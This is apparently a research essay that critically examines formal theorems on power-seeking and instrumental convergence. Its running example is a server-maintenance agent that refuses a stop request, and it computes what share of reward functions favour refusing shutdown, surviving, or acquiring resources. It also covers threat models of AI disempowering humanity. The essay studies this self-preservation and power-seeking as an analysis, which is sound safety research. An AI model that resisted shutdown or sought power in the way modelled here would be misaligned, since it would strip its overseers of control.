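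Suppose, as before, that traffic on the server is light or heavy and switches with a probability of 1% each hour. The agent knows that traffic is light at the start and learns nothing more about it. If b is its probability for heavy traffic, an hour later that probability is

b′ = 0.99b + 0.01(1−b) = 0.01 + 0.98b.

Starting from 0, the belief moves to 0.01, 0.0198, 0.0294 and so on, approaching 1/2 without reaching it. No belief occurs twice, although the traffic keeps returning to both levels. Observations make the path less regular but rarely bring the belief back to an exact earlier value. A return normally requires an observation that removes all doubt. If the agent received an accurate traffic report every midnight, for example, its belief would reset to 0 or 1 each day.

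Even then, the reward swaps in the proof would not always be valid. The reward of a belief is the expected reward of the hidden state, so the reward at b = 1/4 must lie exactly halfway between the rewards at b = 0 and b = 1/2. Swapping the rewards at 0 and 1/4 breaks this rule unless light and heavy traffic are equally good. Turner and colleagues left partly observable environments to future work.

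### The pixel-flipping environment

Turner had expected this extension to be hard, but he worked out the basics in a half-hour conversation with John Wentworth. In his version, the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations. At each step t it takes an action a_t and receives an observation o_t, with a probability that can depend on everything before it:

E(o_t | a₁ o₁ … a_t).

The run ends after T steps. A utility function assigns a number to each complete observation history, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility. A policy can use the whole past, and each policy produces a lottery over histories. Hidden states affect the lottery's probabilities, but the modeller doesn't have to give them rewards. Nothing needs to recur, because each history counts as a single outcome.

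Turner's main example is again the pixel-flipping agent that "dies" if it flips the first pixel in the first step, now with an image of w × w pixels and with histories that leave out its actions. If it flips the second pixel first, it can go on flipping any of the w² pixels at every remaining step. Each new image reveals which pixel has changed, so different sequences of flips always produce different histories. The living agent can therefore produce

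N = (w²)^(T−1)

histories, and the dead agent only one. There are N ways to swap the dead agent's history with one of the others. By the n/(n+1) rule, at least N/(N+1) of the reorderings of any utility function make flipping the second pixel at least as good as flipping the first. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels and T = 50, N is (10⁴)^49, or 10^196.

This fraction compares only two first actions. Flipping any of the other 9,998 pixels leaves the agent just as free as flipping the second, so if all histories have different utilities, flipping the second pixel is the best first action in about one in 9,999 reorderings.

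The rule also covers a partial loss of control. Suppose flipping the first pixel restricts the agent to the first two pixels from then on, instead of killing it. The agent can still produce 2^49 histories, or about 5.6 × 10^14. Turner wrote that this set fits into the larger one at least 10^182 times, but he had rounded 2^49 down to 10^14 before dividing. The correct number is about 1.8 × 10^181, which makes no practical difference.

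Turner conveyed how extreme the first fraction is by comparing it with the odds of picking the same atom twice from the whole universe. Shah pointed out in the comments that the comparison makes sense only if all utility functions are equally likely.

### Why state-based rewards weaken the tendency

Turner also modelled the 2 × 2 image as an MDP in which the final image lasts forever and the agent maximises average reward, so only the final image matters. He counted 16 final images for a living agent and one for a dead agent, which gives 16/17. This fraction is slightly too high because every flip changes the number of white pixels by one, so after a fixed number of flips that number is either always odd or always even. A living agent can therefore reach only 8 of the 16 images at the last step, and the correct fraction is 8/9. His comparison still holds, because the same agent can produce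 4^49 observation histories, or about 3 × 10^29.

With the larger image, the agent can reach about 1.5 × 10^133 final images. An average of about 7 × 10^62 histories lead to each one, mostly because the same flips can be made in different orders.

The maintenance agent shows the same effect on a small scale. Suppose the three-hour version of the server model has a status page that shows the current configuration, or stays blank if the agent accepts the stop request.

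| What the utility depends on | Results after refusing | Results after accepting | Share of reorderings that favour refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full sequence of status pages | 64 | 1 | 64/65 |
| The hours spent in each configuration, valued in any way | 20 | 1 | 20/21 |
| A fixed reward per hour for each configuration and for Off, added up | 4 that can be uniquely best | 1 | 4/5 |
| The last status page only | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |

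The third row shows why adding up rewards over time weakens the tendency. Three hours can be divided among four configurations in 20 ways, but a mixed schedule, like a cycle through several configurations, can never be uniquely best. The count therefore includes only the four schedules that keep one configuration throughout.

Letting the rewards vary from hour to hour allows more utility functions, but still far from all of them. For example, adding up hourly rewards cannot produce a utility of 1 for seeing configurations 2, 4 and 1 in that order and 0 for every other history. The totals for "2, 4, 1" and "2, 2, 2" must together equal the totals for "2, 4, 2" and "2, 2, 1", because both pairs contain the same configurations in the same hours. But with this utility function, the first pair adds up to 1 and the second to 0.

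### Whether the theorems were ever about MDPs

Turner concluded that the theorems "were never about MDPs". If we write a lottery as a list of probabilities a and a utility function as a list of numbers u, the expected utility is the sum of their products, a·u. The theorems then concern how often a set A contains one of the best lotteries in the set C of everything available:

highest a·u in A ≥ highest c·u in C.

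Turner and Tadepalli state the conditions in an appendix. An outcome can be a visit to a state, a whole trajectory or the receipt of a physical item. The larger set must contain n copies of the smaller one, and each swap that produces a copy must leave C as a whole unchanged. In the pixel environment, each swap exchanges the dead agent's history with one other history, so the conditions hold.

Turner is right that the proof uses neither the Markov property nor recurrence, and that an RSD is just one kind of lottery over states. But his clean results assume deterministic observations, where each policy leads to one history and one can swap any two histories. The agent can then predict everything it will see from its own actions, so the hidden part of the world makes no difference to it.

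If hidden traffic affects the response times on the status page, each plan leads to a lottery over many histories, and one set of lotteries is no longer guaranteed to contain a copy of another. Turner later listed as a remaining limitation that the results don't deal with an agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. His version therefore permits partial observability, but its striking fractions come from cases where it has no effect.

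Turner notes that the even split from the action log also returns if the agent observes its previous action at the next step. This applies to a language-model agent that reads its own earlier output and keeps running after losing access to the server.

### Infinite sets of options

The proofs also need finitely many lotteries. Turner suspects this requirement isn't essential, but he says the mathematics gets much harder without it and a few key results break. One reason is that an infinite set may have no best option, as with the agent that waits forever.

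Suppose the agent can choose any whole number k from 2 upwards, and gets result X with probability 1−1/k and result Y otherwise. If Y is better, k = 2 is uniquely best. If X is better, a larger k is always an improvement, so no choice is best. The theorems allow one to ignore options that are never uniquely best, but here that would remove every option except k = 2, which is the worst option for an agent that prefers X.

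Counting copies also fails when the run never ends. Suppose refusing gives the agent four choices per hour and accepting gives it two, all with visible effects. Over T hours, refusing leads to 4^T histories and accepting to 2^T, so refusing's share is 2^T/(2^T+1), which approaches 1 as T grows. In an endless run, both sets of histories are infinite and have the same size, so one can pair their members exactly, and the swap argument gives a tie.

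Replacing the count with random utilities doesn't restore the difference. If every history has an independent random utility between 0 and 1, both infinite sets contain histories with utilities arbitrarily close to 1. The forum post *categorical measure theoretic approach to optimal policies* attempts a formalisation that its author considers closer to intuition but harder to work with. Turner and Tadepalli say their main theorem doesn't assume a finite environment, but they don't see how to apply it to partly observable MDPs with infinitely many states. Lewandowski and colleagues derived this kind of model for an agent embedded in its environment.

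Turner replies that a finite mind can consider only finitely many outcomes and plan only over a finite horizon with finitely many actions. This gives good reason to expect finite sets in practice, but it undermines the enormous fractions. An agent that had compared a billion plans a second since the Big Bang would have examined about 4 × 10^26 plans, fewer than the 3 × 10^29 histories available after a single first move in the 2 × 2 environment. If only the plans it considers count, the fraction depends on how the agent searches.

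Suppose the maintenance agent makes ten plans by choosing every action at random, including its answer to the stop request. On average, five plans refuse and five accept, and all the accepting plans produce the same blank history. If the five refusing plans produce different histories, the agent compares six histories, so refusing is best in 5/6 of the reorderings instead of 64/65. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the larger fraction still holds if the agent draws its options uniformly from the full set and picks the best. But this requires drawing histories uniformly, which choosing actions at random doesn't do.

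Agents can often find a good plan without comparing every history. If rewards add up over time, the maintenance agent can choose the best configuration for each hour separately. An agent with an arbitrary utility function over histories has no such shortcut, because it can't infer the value of one history from the value of another.

### Whether real goals look like this

A typical utility function over the histories of the 2 × 2 environment consists of about 10^30 unrelated numbers. No real system could store it, so a real agent's goal must follow a shorter rule. The rule can still depend on the whole history, as "never restart the server twice in one day" does, but it will give many histories the same value.

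This matters for Turner's suggestion, drawn from his comparison, that giving AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than giving an optimal reinforcement learner a random reward function. That follows if someone picks the function at random, but we can infer little from it about goals that people write down or train into a system.

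Real goals also usually concern the world rather than the agent's view of it. Someone who wants a fast website wants the server to be configured well, and the status page is only evidence of that. If the agent could edit the page, it could produce all 64 histories without touching the server, and the count would be the same.

In a later post, Turner accepted that practical objectives reward features an agent can observe, such as points in a game, and that most reorderings of these objectives are implausibly complex. One of his examples is the strategy game StarCraft II, where the reward is a weighted sum of the resources the agent holds at the end. If any weight is positive, a well-trained agent gathers as much of that resource as it can. If all the weights are negative, it gets rid of its resources and then has no incentive to avoid losing. Reordering all-negative weights never makes one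 positive, so counting reorderings cannot show which kind of agent is more common. That depends on the weights designers are likely to choose.

### Money and influence

Turner also cautioned that the theorems don't directly show that gaining money or social influence is instrumentally convergent. He expected researchers to eventually explain such resources in terms of formal power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise treats resources and information as ways of increasing an agent's power, but holds that one can't always rank options by power without substantive information about the agent's final goals.

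A variant of the server model shows why money requires a separate argument. Suppose that after refusing the stop request, the agent can earn credit only in the first hour. Doing so takes the whole hour and raises the number of available configurations from four to six for the remaining hours. Over T hours, the agent has 6^(T−1) possible histories if it earns credit, compared with 4^T if it doesn't.

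| Length of the run | Histories after earning credit | Histories without earning credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 36 | 64 |
| 4 hours | 216 | 256 |
| 5 hours | 1,296 | 1,024 |

For arbitrary utilities over histories, earning credit is worse under most reorderings of the utilities if the run lasts three or four hours, and better under most if it lasts five or more. If only the final configuration matters, earning credit is never worse in runs of two hours or more, because the original four configurations remain available. Whether credit is worth earning therefore depends on the horizon and the kind of utility function, even in the same environment.

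Thorstad separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A utility function over histories can include such values, since its output can depend on the robbery as well as the money. But counting reorderings gives no special weight to functions that include them, so the count can't show how likely an agent is to have these values.

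Thorstad adds that the argument for existential risk needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. The fractions 4/5 and 64/65 describe the share of reorderings that favour refusing one stop request. They don't measure how much power an agent would later seek.

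## Comparing options whose results depend on chance

An agent acting on real systems often has only some probability of getting the result it wants, because updates fail and other people interfere. This makes the theorems harder to apply even when the agent knows the probabilities, because the similarity condition compares exact shares of time.

### How noise breaks the similarity condition

Suppose that after refusing the stop request, the maintenance agent has one attempt to set up one of the four configurations. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, in which case the configuration lasts forever. Otherwise the server goes off for good. Accepting the request always leads to Off.

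Theorem 6.13 requires a swap of states that turns "always off" into one of the refusing options. A swap can move Off's share of 1 to another state, but it can't split that share into 0.9 and 0.1, so the theorem doesn't apply. Corollary 6.14 doesn't help either, because Off is now the only 1-cycle the agent can reach with certainty.

Comparing the options directly does. Trying configuration i is better than accepting when

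0.9 · R(configuration i) + 0.1 · R(Off) > R(Off),

which simplifies to R(configuration i) > R(Off). A failed attempt gives the agent exactly what accepting would have given it, so failure drops out of the comparison. Refusing is still average-optimal in 4/5 of the reorderings, and this holds for any success rates above zero, even if each configuration has a different one. The similarity condition is sufficient for the conclusion but not necessary.

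Turner and colleagues' caveat about randomness applies only when the randomness differs between options. If every command, including shutdown, worked with probability 0.9 and otherwise left the server in the same crashed state, swapping Off with configuration 1 would still turn one option into the other. But if shutdown worked with probability 0.9 and the configurations with probability 0.91, no swap would do this. Success rates estimated from data will almost never match exactly.

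Turner and Tadepalli's more general theorem covers the noisy server. Its condition, which they call retargetability, concerns the agent's decisions rather than the shape of its options. Swapping the reward of Off with that of any of the four configurations changes the agent's decision from accepting to refusing, so the n/(n+1) rule again guarantees 4/5. However, applying the theorem requires knowing how the agent decides under each reordering, which is most of what the theorem was supposed to establish.

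### Failures that lead somewhere new

The calculation was easy because failing and accepting had the same result. Suppose instead that a failed attempt permanently damages the server, leaving it in one of two damaged states, each with probability 0.05. The model now has eight states, and the answer depends on which reward functions we reorder.

| Rewards | Reorderings that favour refusing | Reorderings that favour accepting | Ties |
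|---|---|---|---|
| One state has 1, the rest have 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| One state has 0, the rest have 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

In the second row, an agent that dislikes one of the damaged states accepts, because Off is as good as any configuration and carries no risk. An agent that dislikes one configuration is indifferent between accepting and refusing, because it can pick another configuration. Each answer does worse in one of these two orbits, so neither is optimal for most reward functions in Turner's sense. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, refusing is optimal with probability 0.9 × 4/5 + 0.1 × 1/2, or 77%.

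### Decision trees without recurrence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, models an agent's options as lotteries over final outcomes, so it needs neither recurrent states nor a discount rate. The agent moves through a finite decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes, each with a utility between 0 and 1. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice, possibly at random, and each strategy produces a lottery over the outcomes. Each point in the tree therefore gives the agent a set of available lotteries, and the agent moves to the point whose set contains the lottery with the highest expected utility.

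Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function from a probability distribution with three properties. Every reordering of a utility function is equally likely, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The agent picks randomly between tied options. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution with the three properties.

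The simplest measure of power is inclusion, by which one position gives more power than another if its set of lotteries contains all of the other's and at least one more. By Proposition 1, this ranking is strictly convergent. The larger set is never worse, because it contains every lottery in the smaller one. It is sometimes better because the agent can randomise, which makes the smaller set convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its lotteries. For any lottery outside a convex set, some utility function ranks that lottery above everything inside. Slightly different utility functions do the same, and together they have a positive probability.

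The noisy server meets this condition only if the agent can still switch the server off for good after refusing. Refusing then leaves open every option that accepting does. If no two outcomes have equal utility, the agent refuses in the 4/5 of cases where a configuration is best and in half of the remaining cases, where it is indifferent, for a total of 90%. In the original version, where a refusing agent can end up off only by accident, neither the options after refusing nor those after accepting include all of the others.

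Interiority is more demanding because it requires the smaller set to lie strictly inside the larger one, so that the agent could shift a little probability in any direction from any lottery in the smaller set and stay within the larger set. According to Proposition 2, this ranking is absolutely convergent. The proof takes the best lottery in the smaller set and moves some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The new lottery is still in the larger set and has a higher expected utility, so every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes prefers the larger set.

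Such an agent will also take a risk to reach the stronger position. If its best expected utility is 0.8 there and 0.5 in the weaker position, it will accept any chance below 37.5% of ending up with an outcome worth 0. But interiority can't apply to a stop request that is certain to work, because being off with probability 1 is a corner of the space of lotteries and can't lie in the interior of any set of lotteries.

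Tarsney uses these two results to support more familiar claims. Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Survival expands the set if a surviving agent could get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. He calls this condition an idealisation, and it fails for the maintenance agent, because a server that the agent leaves alone keeps running.

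### When a larger set of options gives no advantage

One option's set of lotteries rarely contains another's, because most choices rule something out. Tarsney's third measure, permuted inclusion, therefore allows outcomes to be relabelled. A position has at least as much power as another if its set contains the other's after some reordering of the outcomes. Tarsney states in Proposition 3 that this ranking is weakly but not strictly convergent. The argument for weak convergence is close to Turner's. Reordered utility functions are equally likely, so a set and its relabelled copy should be the better choice equally often, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse.

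This argument works if the relabelling swaps outcomes in pairs, as Turner and colleagues require. It can fail under other reorderings, which Tarsney allows, so the proposition needs the restriction to paired swaps. Compare the lotteries (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) over three outcomes. Each is a relabelled copy of the other, so the proposition implies that an agent is equally likely to choose either. Suppose the agent values one outcome at nearly 1 and the other two at nearly 0, with each outcome equally likely to be the valued one. The first lottery is better only if the valued outcome is the first one, so the agent chooses it about a third of the time.

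The second part, that the ranking isn't strictly convergent, rests on a counterexample that does use a paired swap. An agent can go up or down:

| Choice | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the only lottery available after going up into the first option after going down, so going down gives more power. But outcome 3 has the same probability in every lottery, so the agent's choice depends only on how it ranks the other two. It goes up if it prefers outcome 1 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and each preference is equally likely. The second option after going down only benefits agents that would have gone down without it.

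The example also shows that the second half of Theorem 6.13 is too strong. If the three outcomes are terminal states, the lotteries are RSDs and both conditions of the theorem hold. The second option after going down is outside the copy and is uniquely best for some reward functions. The theorem therefore rules out an even split, but every orbit splits evenly. The example does not affect the first half, that going down is favoured at least as often, or Corollary 6.14, whose extra options are 1-cycles and not lotteries.

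A fourth measure requires the relabelled copy to lie strictly inside the larger set. With paired swaps, this is enough to make the agent more likely than not to choose the larger set, because the extra room on all sides of the copy leads some agents to choose the larger set when they would otherwise have preferred the smaller one.

### Why no measure of power ranks every choice

One could try to rank all positions with a single number, such as the highest probability the agent can give to an event, averaged over all events. Proposition 5 rules out any complete ranking that predicts the choices of random agents. For the proof, Tarsney constructs two positions that different kinds of agents rank in opposite ways. With five outcomes, they work as follows:

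- In the first position, the agent removes one outcome, and the other four each have probability 1/4.
- In the second, the agent raises one outcome to probability 3/7, and the other four each have probability 1/7.

An agent that is easy to please values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1, and gets 1 in the first position and 6/7 in the second. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, and gets 1/4 in the first position and 3/7 in the second. Distributions that almost always produce one kind of agent still have all three properties, so we can't use ignorance about goals to determine which position a random agent is more likely to choose. The two kinds of agents also disagree about the server with damaged states, because easy-to-please agents mostly want to avoid a bad accident and hard-to-please agents want the chance of a favourite result.

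The difficulty shrinks when one option offers nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with near-certainty. An agent that can give any outcome it chooses a probability of at least 1−ε can get within ε of the highest possible expected utility, whatever its goals. In the noisy server where shutdown remains available after refusing, ε is 0.1. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless they already expect good results without it or the downsides of pursuing it are too great. He expects instrumental convergence to be much less predictive in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

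This argument is sound, but whether an agent has nearly absolute power depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. An agent that controls which configuration runs may have little control over what users do with the website. An agent can also have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who would all go along with anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the order. He does not settle when seeking power means taking it from others.

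### Random desires and a preference for certainty

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) also starts from random goals and expected utility, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It differs from Tarsney mainly in what counts as the same result. Tarsney allows two choices to lead to the same outcome, whereas Gallow includes the choice in the description of each result, since an agent may care about that too. A server that is off because the agent accepted is then a different result from one that is off because an attempt failed. One choice can therefore never offer every result that another offers, so Tarsney's first two propositions never apply.

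Gallow assumes that how much the agent wants one result is independent of how much it wants any other, and that these desires are symmetric around a common average. His Proposition 3 states that the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. This is because the difference between the plans' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent symmetric quantities, so it is as likely to be positive as negative.

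With three or more plans, however, some can be more likely than others to be the best. If the desires follow the same bell curve, the typical distance of a plan's expected utility from the average is proportional to

√(P₁² + P₂² + …),

where P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities of the plan's possible results. This is 1 for a certain result, about 0.91 for a 90/10 gamble and about 0.32 for ten equally likely results. As with the aftermaths that chance selects, averaging pulls a plan towards the middle, so a plan that leaves less to chance is more likely to be the best of all, and also the worst. This is Gallow's Proposition 4. With one certain way to accept and four 90/10 gambles after refusing, accepting is best about 21.6% of the time instead of 20%. Even without the bell curve, each of n plans has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being best, which is 1/16 here.

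Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices later. Suppose an agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes, the first is the best only one time in ten, so the agent will usually wait. This is true both of agents that commit to a plan at the start and of agents that predict their own later choices, though for different reasons. A third bias is towards keeping one's present desires. In one of his examples, an agent that changes its desires will certainly end up with a, while one that keeps them can still choose between a and b. If the three results (changing and getting a, keeping and getting a, and keeping and getting b) are equally likely to be the favourite, keeping is best two thirds of the time.

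The bias towards certainty can conflict with the bias towards more choices. Suppose the maintenance agent can shut down in two ways, with or without erasing the disk, and both are certain to work. If it refuses to shut down, it can try any of four configurations, but each leads to ten equally likely results. Refusing therefore has four plans to accepting's two, which favours refusing if we only count plans. But the value of each refusing plan is an average over its ten results, so it tends to be closer to the overall average, and accepting is best about 60% of the time.

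An option that leaves more choices can also be more dangerous. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Most of its possible plans start by playing, so an agent with random desires will usually play, despite a one in six chance of death each time. Gallow thinks it is equally unclear how this tendency would affect human survival. A plan to eliminate humans could leave a great deal to chance because it depends on how they respond, and a world with fewer deliberating agents might present fewer choices. Thorstad uses the point about fewer choices to argue against inferring that an agent that preserves its options will disempower people.

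### Independent desires and the value of resources

Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving technology or staying alive. One objection is that none of the decisions he works through includes an action like acquiring resources, which sacrifices something now to increase the effect of later actions. Even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred, the best plan could still nearly always begin with such an action.

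Whether a larger budget helps the maintenance agent depends on how its desires for different results are related. Suppose the agent can either change the server's memory by −1, 0 or +1 gigabytes, or first obtain a larger budget and then change the memory by −10, 0 or +10. Each route offers three certain results. If desires for all six results are independent, each route is equally likely to contain the best one, so the budget gives no advantage. If the agent instead only wants as much memory as possible, or as little as possible, the budget lets it change the memory ten times as much in the direction it wants, so a free budget is always worth obtaining.

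Assuming independence removes the advantage because +10 is then no more extreme than +1. Under most goals, similar results have similar value, so being able to reach distant results has value that counting the results doesn't capture. The lack of a general bias in Gallow's model is therefore weak evidence about decisions that involve resources. Real agents still might not seek resources, since obtaining them has drawbacks and some goals need only a small change. Gallow assigns no probabilities to the kinds of decisions an agent will face because he knows of no natural way to do so.

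### What a theorem for almost similar options would need

Turner and colleagues left "almost similar" sets of RSDs to future work. A theorem about them would need a measure of how far two sets are from an exact match. Let δ be the share of time one must move between states to turn the swapped version of accepting into an available way of refusing. In the first noisy server, the swapped version spends all of its time in configuration 1 and the available option spends only 0.9 of its time there, so δ is 0.1.

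Moving a share δ changes the average reward by at most δ times the range of the rewards. The swap argument uses the approximate match twice, once for each option, so if accepting is better by more than 2δ times the range, exchanging the two rewards makes refusing better. The number of reorderings that favour refusing is therefore at least the number that favour accepting by more than this margin.

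The guarantee is weak unless the noise is small. With random rewards between 0 and 1, accepting is better in 20% of cases in the first noisy server, but it is better by more than the margin of 0.2 in only 5.7% of cases. The argument pairs only this 5.7% with cases that favour refusing. If attempts failed only 1% of the time, the margin would be 0.02 and the argument would cover 18.1 of the 20 percentage points.

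The remaining cases are near-ties, and a theorem must exclude them to guarantee a majority in every orbit. The server with damaged states is an example. If one state has a reward of 0 and the rest have 1, twice as many reorderings favour accepting as refusing, no matter how rarely an attempt fails. Without noise, an agent that disliked a damaged state would have been indifferent, but any risk of damage makes it accept.

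A workable theorem would therefore have to ignore small differences in reward or assume a distribution under which near-ties are rare. In the server with damaged states, with independent random rewards and a failure rate of ε, refusing is optimal with probability 0.8 − 0.3ε, so a small failure rate changes this probability only slightly. Tarsney likewise treats the probability of a choice as changing continuously with the available lotteries.

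Turner and Tadepalli come closest with an unproven conjecture about a series of decision procedures that approach a limit. If most reorderings favour the larger set in the limit, they expect the same to hold from some point in the series onwards, under mild conditions they don't specify. They were considering algorithms that run for longer and longer. The conjecture doesn't cover a failure rate that shrinks to zero, because the noisy agent's choices don't approach indifference where the noise-free agent is indifferent. For a model as small as the server, one can avoid the problem by drawing many reward functions from a stated distribution and comparing the two answers directly.

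## Moving from optimal policies to trained agents

Most of the calculations so far assume an agent that always follows the best policy. Finding that policy is easy in the six-state server model because there are only 512 policies to compare. A software agent that chooses among ten commands at each of 100 steps has 10^100 possible command sequences, and to rank them exactly it would also need to know how its environment responds.

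Without recurrence, we lose the standard reason to expect a trained agent to be optimal, as well as the RSDs. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. The proof that it finds an optimal policy requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. In an environment that never repeats, the agent can try at most one action in each state, unless it can restart from the same point, which is possible in a simulator but not on a live server. Without restarts, the agent must generalise from states it has seen, usually with a neural network, and the convergence proofs generally don't extend to that.

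### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a condition on how decisions respond to changes in a parameter. Let f(X | θ) be the probability that a decision procedure brings about a result in the set X when its parameter is θ. The parameter can be a reward function or any other setting that one can reorder. Let A contain only Off, and let B contain the four configurations. The procedure is retargetable from A to B in n ways if n reorderings meet three conditions:

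1. Whenever θ makes A more likely than B, each reordering of θ makes B more likely than A.
2. Every reordered parameter belongs to the set under consideration.
3. Different reorderings never produce the same parameter.

Their Theorem 3.6 gives the n-to-1 majority behind the n/(n+1) rule. A procedure that always shuts down fails the first condition. A procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and shuts down only on 1 is retargetable in five ways, even though it has no goal.

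In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli show that the majority holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available results, if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one. The table gives the probability of refusing the stop request when one of the server's five results has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0.

| How the agent chooses | Off has the 1 | A configuration has the 1 | Average over the five cases |
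|---|---|---|---|
| The best result | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| The worst result, at random if several tie | 100% | 75% | 80% |
| Each result with probability proportional to e^reward | 60% | 85% | 80% |
| A random result | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A random answer to the stop request | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first four rules agree on average because they treat all five results alike except for their rewards, so each rule picks every result equally often over all the reorderings. The last rule picks between two answers rather than among five results. Turner and Tadepalli compare this difference to the one between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

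So an agent can choose badly and still favour refusing, but it must be able to carry out its choice. In a vast environment, working out how to reach a result may be most of the difficulty.

### The example of Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They ask whether a player with 1,000 steps will leave the first room. The answer depends on which differences between outcomes can affect the reward and on how well the learning algorithm explores.

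| Decision procedure | What the reward depends on | Guaranteed ratio of leaving to staying |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm | Items held at the end | None |
| A learner that can explore three more rooms | Items, each with a different positive value | 1 to 1 |
| An exact maximiser | Items, with any values | 3 to 1 |
| An exact maximiser | The final screen, valued in any way | Screens that require leaving, divided by the other reachable screens and rounded down |

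The first room contains only a key. Turner and Tadepalli infer from another team's published score of zero that DQN never collects it. DQN therefore never receives a reward for a sword elsewhere, so changing that reward can't change what it learns.

A learner that can reach three more rooms can also find a sword. If it stays because the key is worth more than the sword, swapping their values makes it leave. An optimal player would leave either way, since it could finish with both items. The 3-to-1 ratio comes from swapping the key's value with that of each of the other three kinds of item.

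Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable because they explore more. They expect this to hold for Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games with rare rewards, but they don't train agents with different rewards to test it.

The outcome also depends on what the training can retarget. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder, which is one of five possible first actions. Training that is retargetable over first actions tends to produce a player that takes one of the other four and dies. Training that is retargetable over final screens tends to produce a player that climbs down, because surviving leads to more final screens than dying does.

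Neither Theorem 3.6 nor the count of final screens requires full observability or recurrence. The count uses only what the player sees at step 1,000. But a learner usually needs repetition to become retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli give a simpler example with five actions and 100 trials, in which the learner finds the best action with probability at least 1−(1−ε/4)^100, where ε is its probability of exploring on each trial. At ε = 0.1, this lower bound is 92%. All 100 trials present the same choice, whereas the maintenance agent may meet a particular stop request only once. In that case, whether its training is retargetable depends on how it generalises from other situations.

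### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that learns a goal in training and then meets a new situation. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions under which the agent's actions in the training states are optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. This behaviour fits both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

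Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal from this set at random. In the new situation, one action is certain to shut the agent down. They also assume that no reward is negative and that none of the states the agent can now reach, including the shutdown state, occurred in training. The agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas in the earlier calculations it usually received Off's reward at every step.

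For a recurrent state s, let V be the expected discounted number of visits under a policy that reaches s and keeps returning:

V = average of Σ γ^(t−1) × [1 if the agent is in s at step t, otherwise 0].

As γ approaches 1, the weight of each visit rises towards 1, so V rises towards the expected total number of visits. That total is infinite for a recurrent state, so V grows without bound and exceeds 1 whenever γ is close enough to 1.

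Now suppose V is greater than 1 and shutting down is optimal. Returning to s repeatedly would earn at least V·R(s), so R(Off) must be at least V·R(s), and therefore greater than R(s), ignoring ties at zero. If we swap the two rewards, the agent can earn at least V·R(Off) by returning to s but only R(s) by shutting down, so it refuses to shut down. Each recurrent state above its threshold provides one such swap, so with n of these states, at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals favour refusing, again ignoring ties.

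The maintenance agent's V for configuration 1 is 1/(1−γ), which exceeds 1 at every γ above 0. The other configurations take one more step to reach, so their V is γ/(1−γ), which exceeds 1 only when γ is above 1/2. The guaranteed share therefore rises from 1/2 to 4/5 once γ passes 1/2. For a configuration that the agent could first reach at step 11, the threshold for γ would be about 0.835.

Rewarding shutdown only once has a larger effect than the number of configurations. With independent random rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, accepting shutdown is optimal in about 1 in 42,000 cases if Off is rewarded once, and in 23% if it is rewarded at every step. The assumption that no reward is negative also matters, because an agent that expected only negative rewards from running would have reason to stop.

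The proof also needs a condition that Krakovna and Kramar don't state. They argue that reordering rewards outside the training states always leaves a goal compatible with training. But suppose the agent could have reached configuration 3 during training and never did. A goal that values configuration 3 very highly would have made going there optimal, so the agent's behaviour rules that goal out. The reordered goal does stay compatible with training if the agent couldn't have reached the new states during training, for example because an operator added the configurations later.

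### What happens when each state occurs only once

The discount threshold rises as returns become rarer. In the server with a yearly calendar, an hour half a year away has V above 1 only if γ is above about 0.99989 per hour. If the calendar repeated every thousand years, the threshold for an hour 500 years away would be about 0.99999989.

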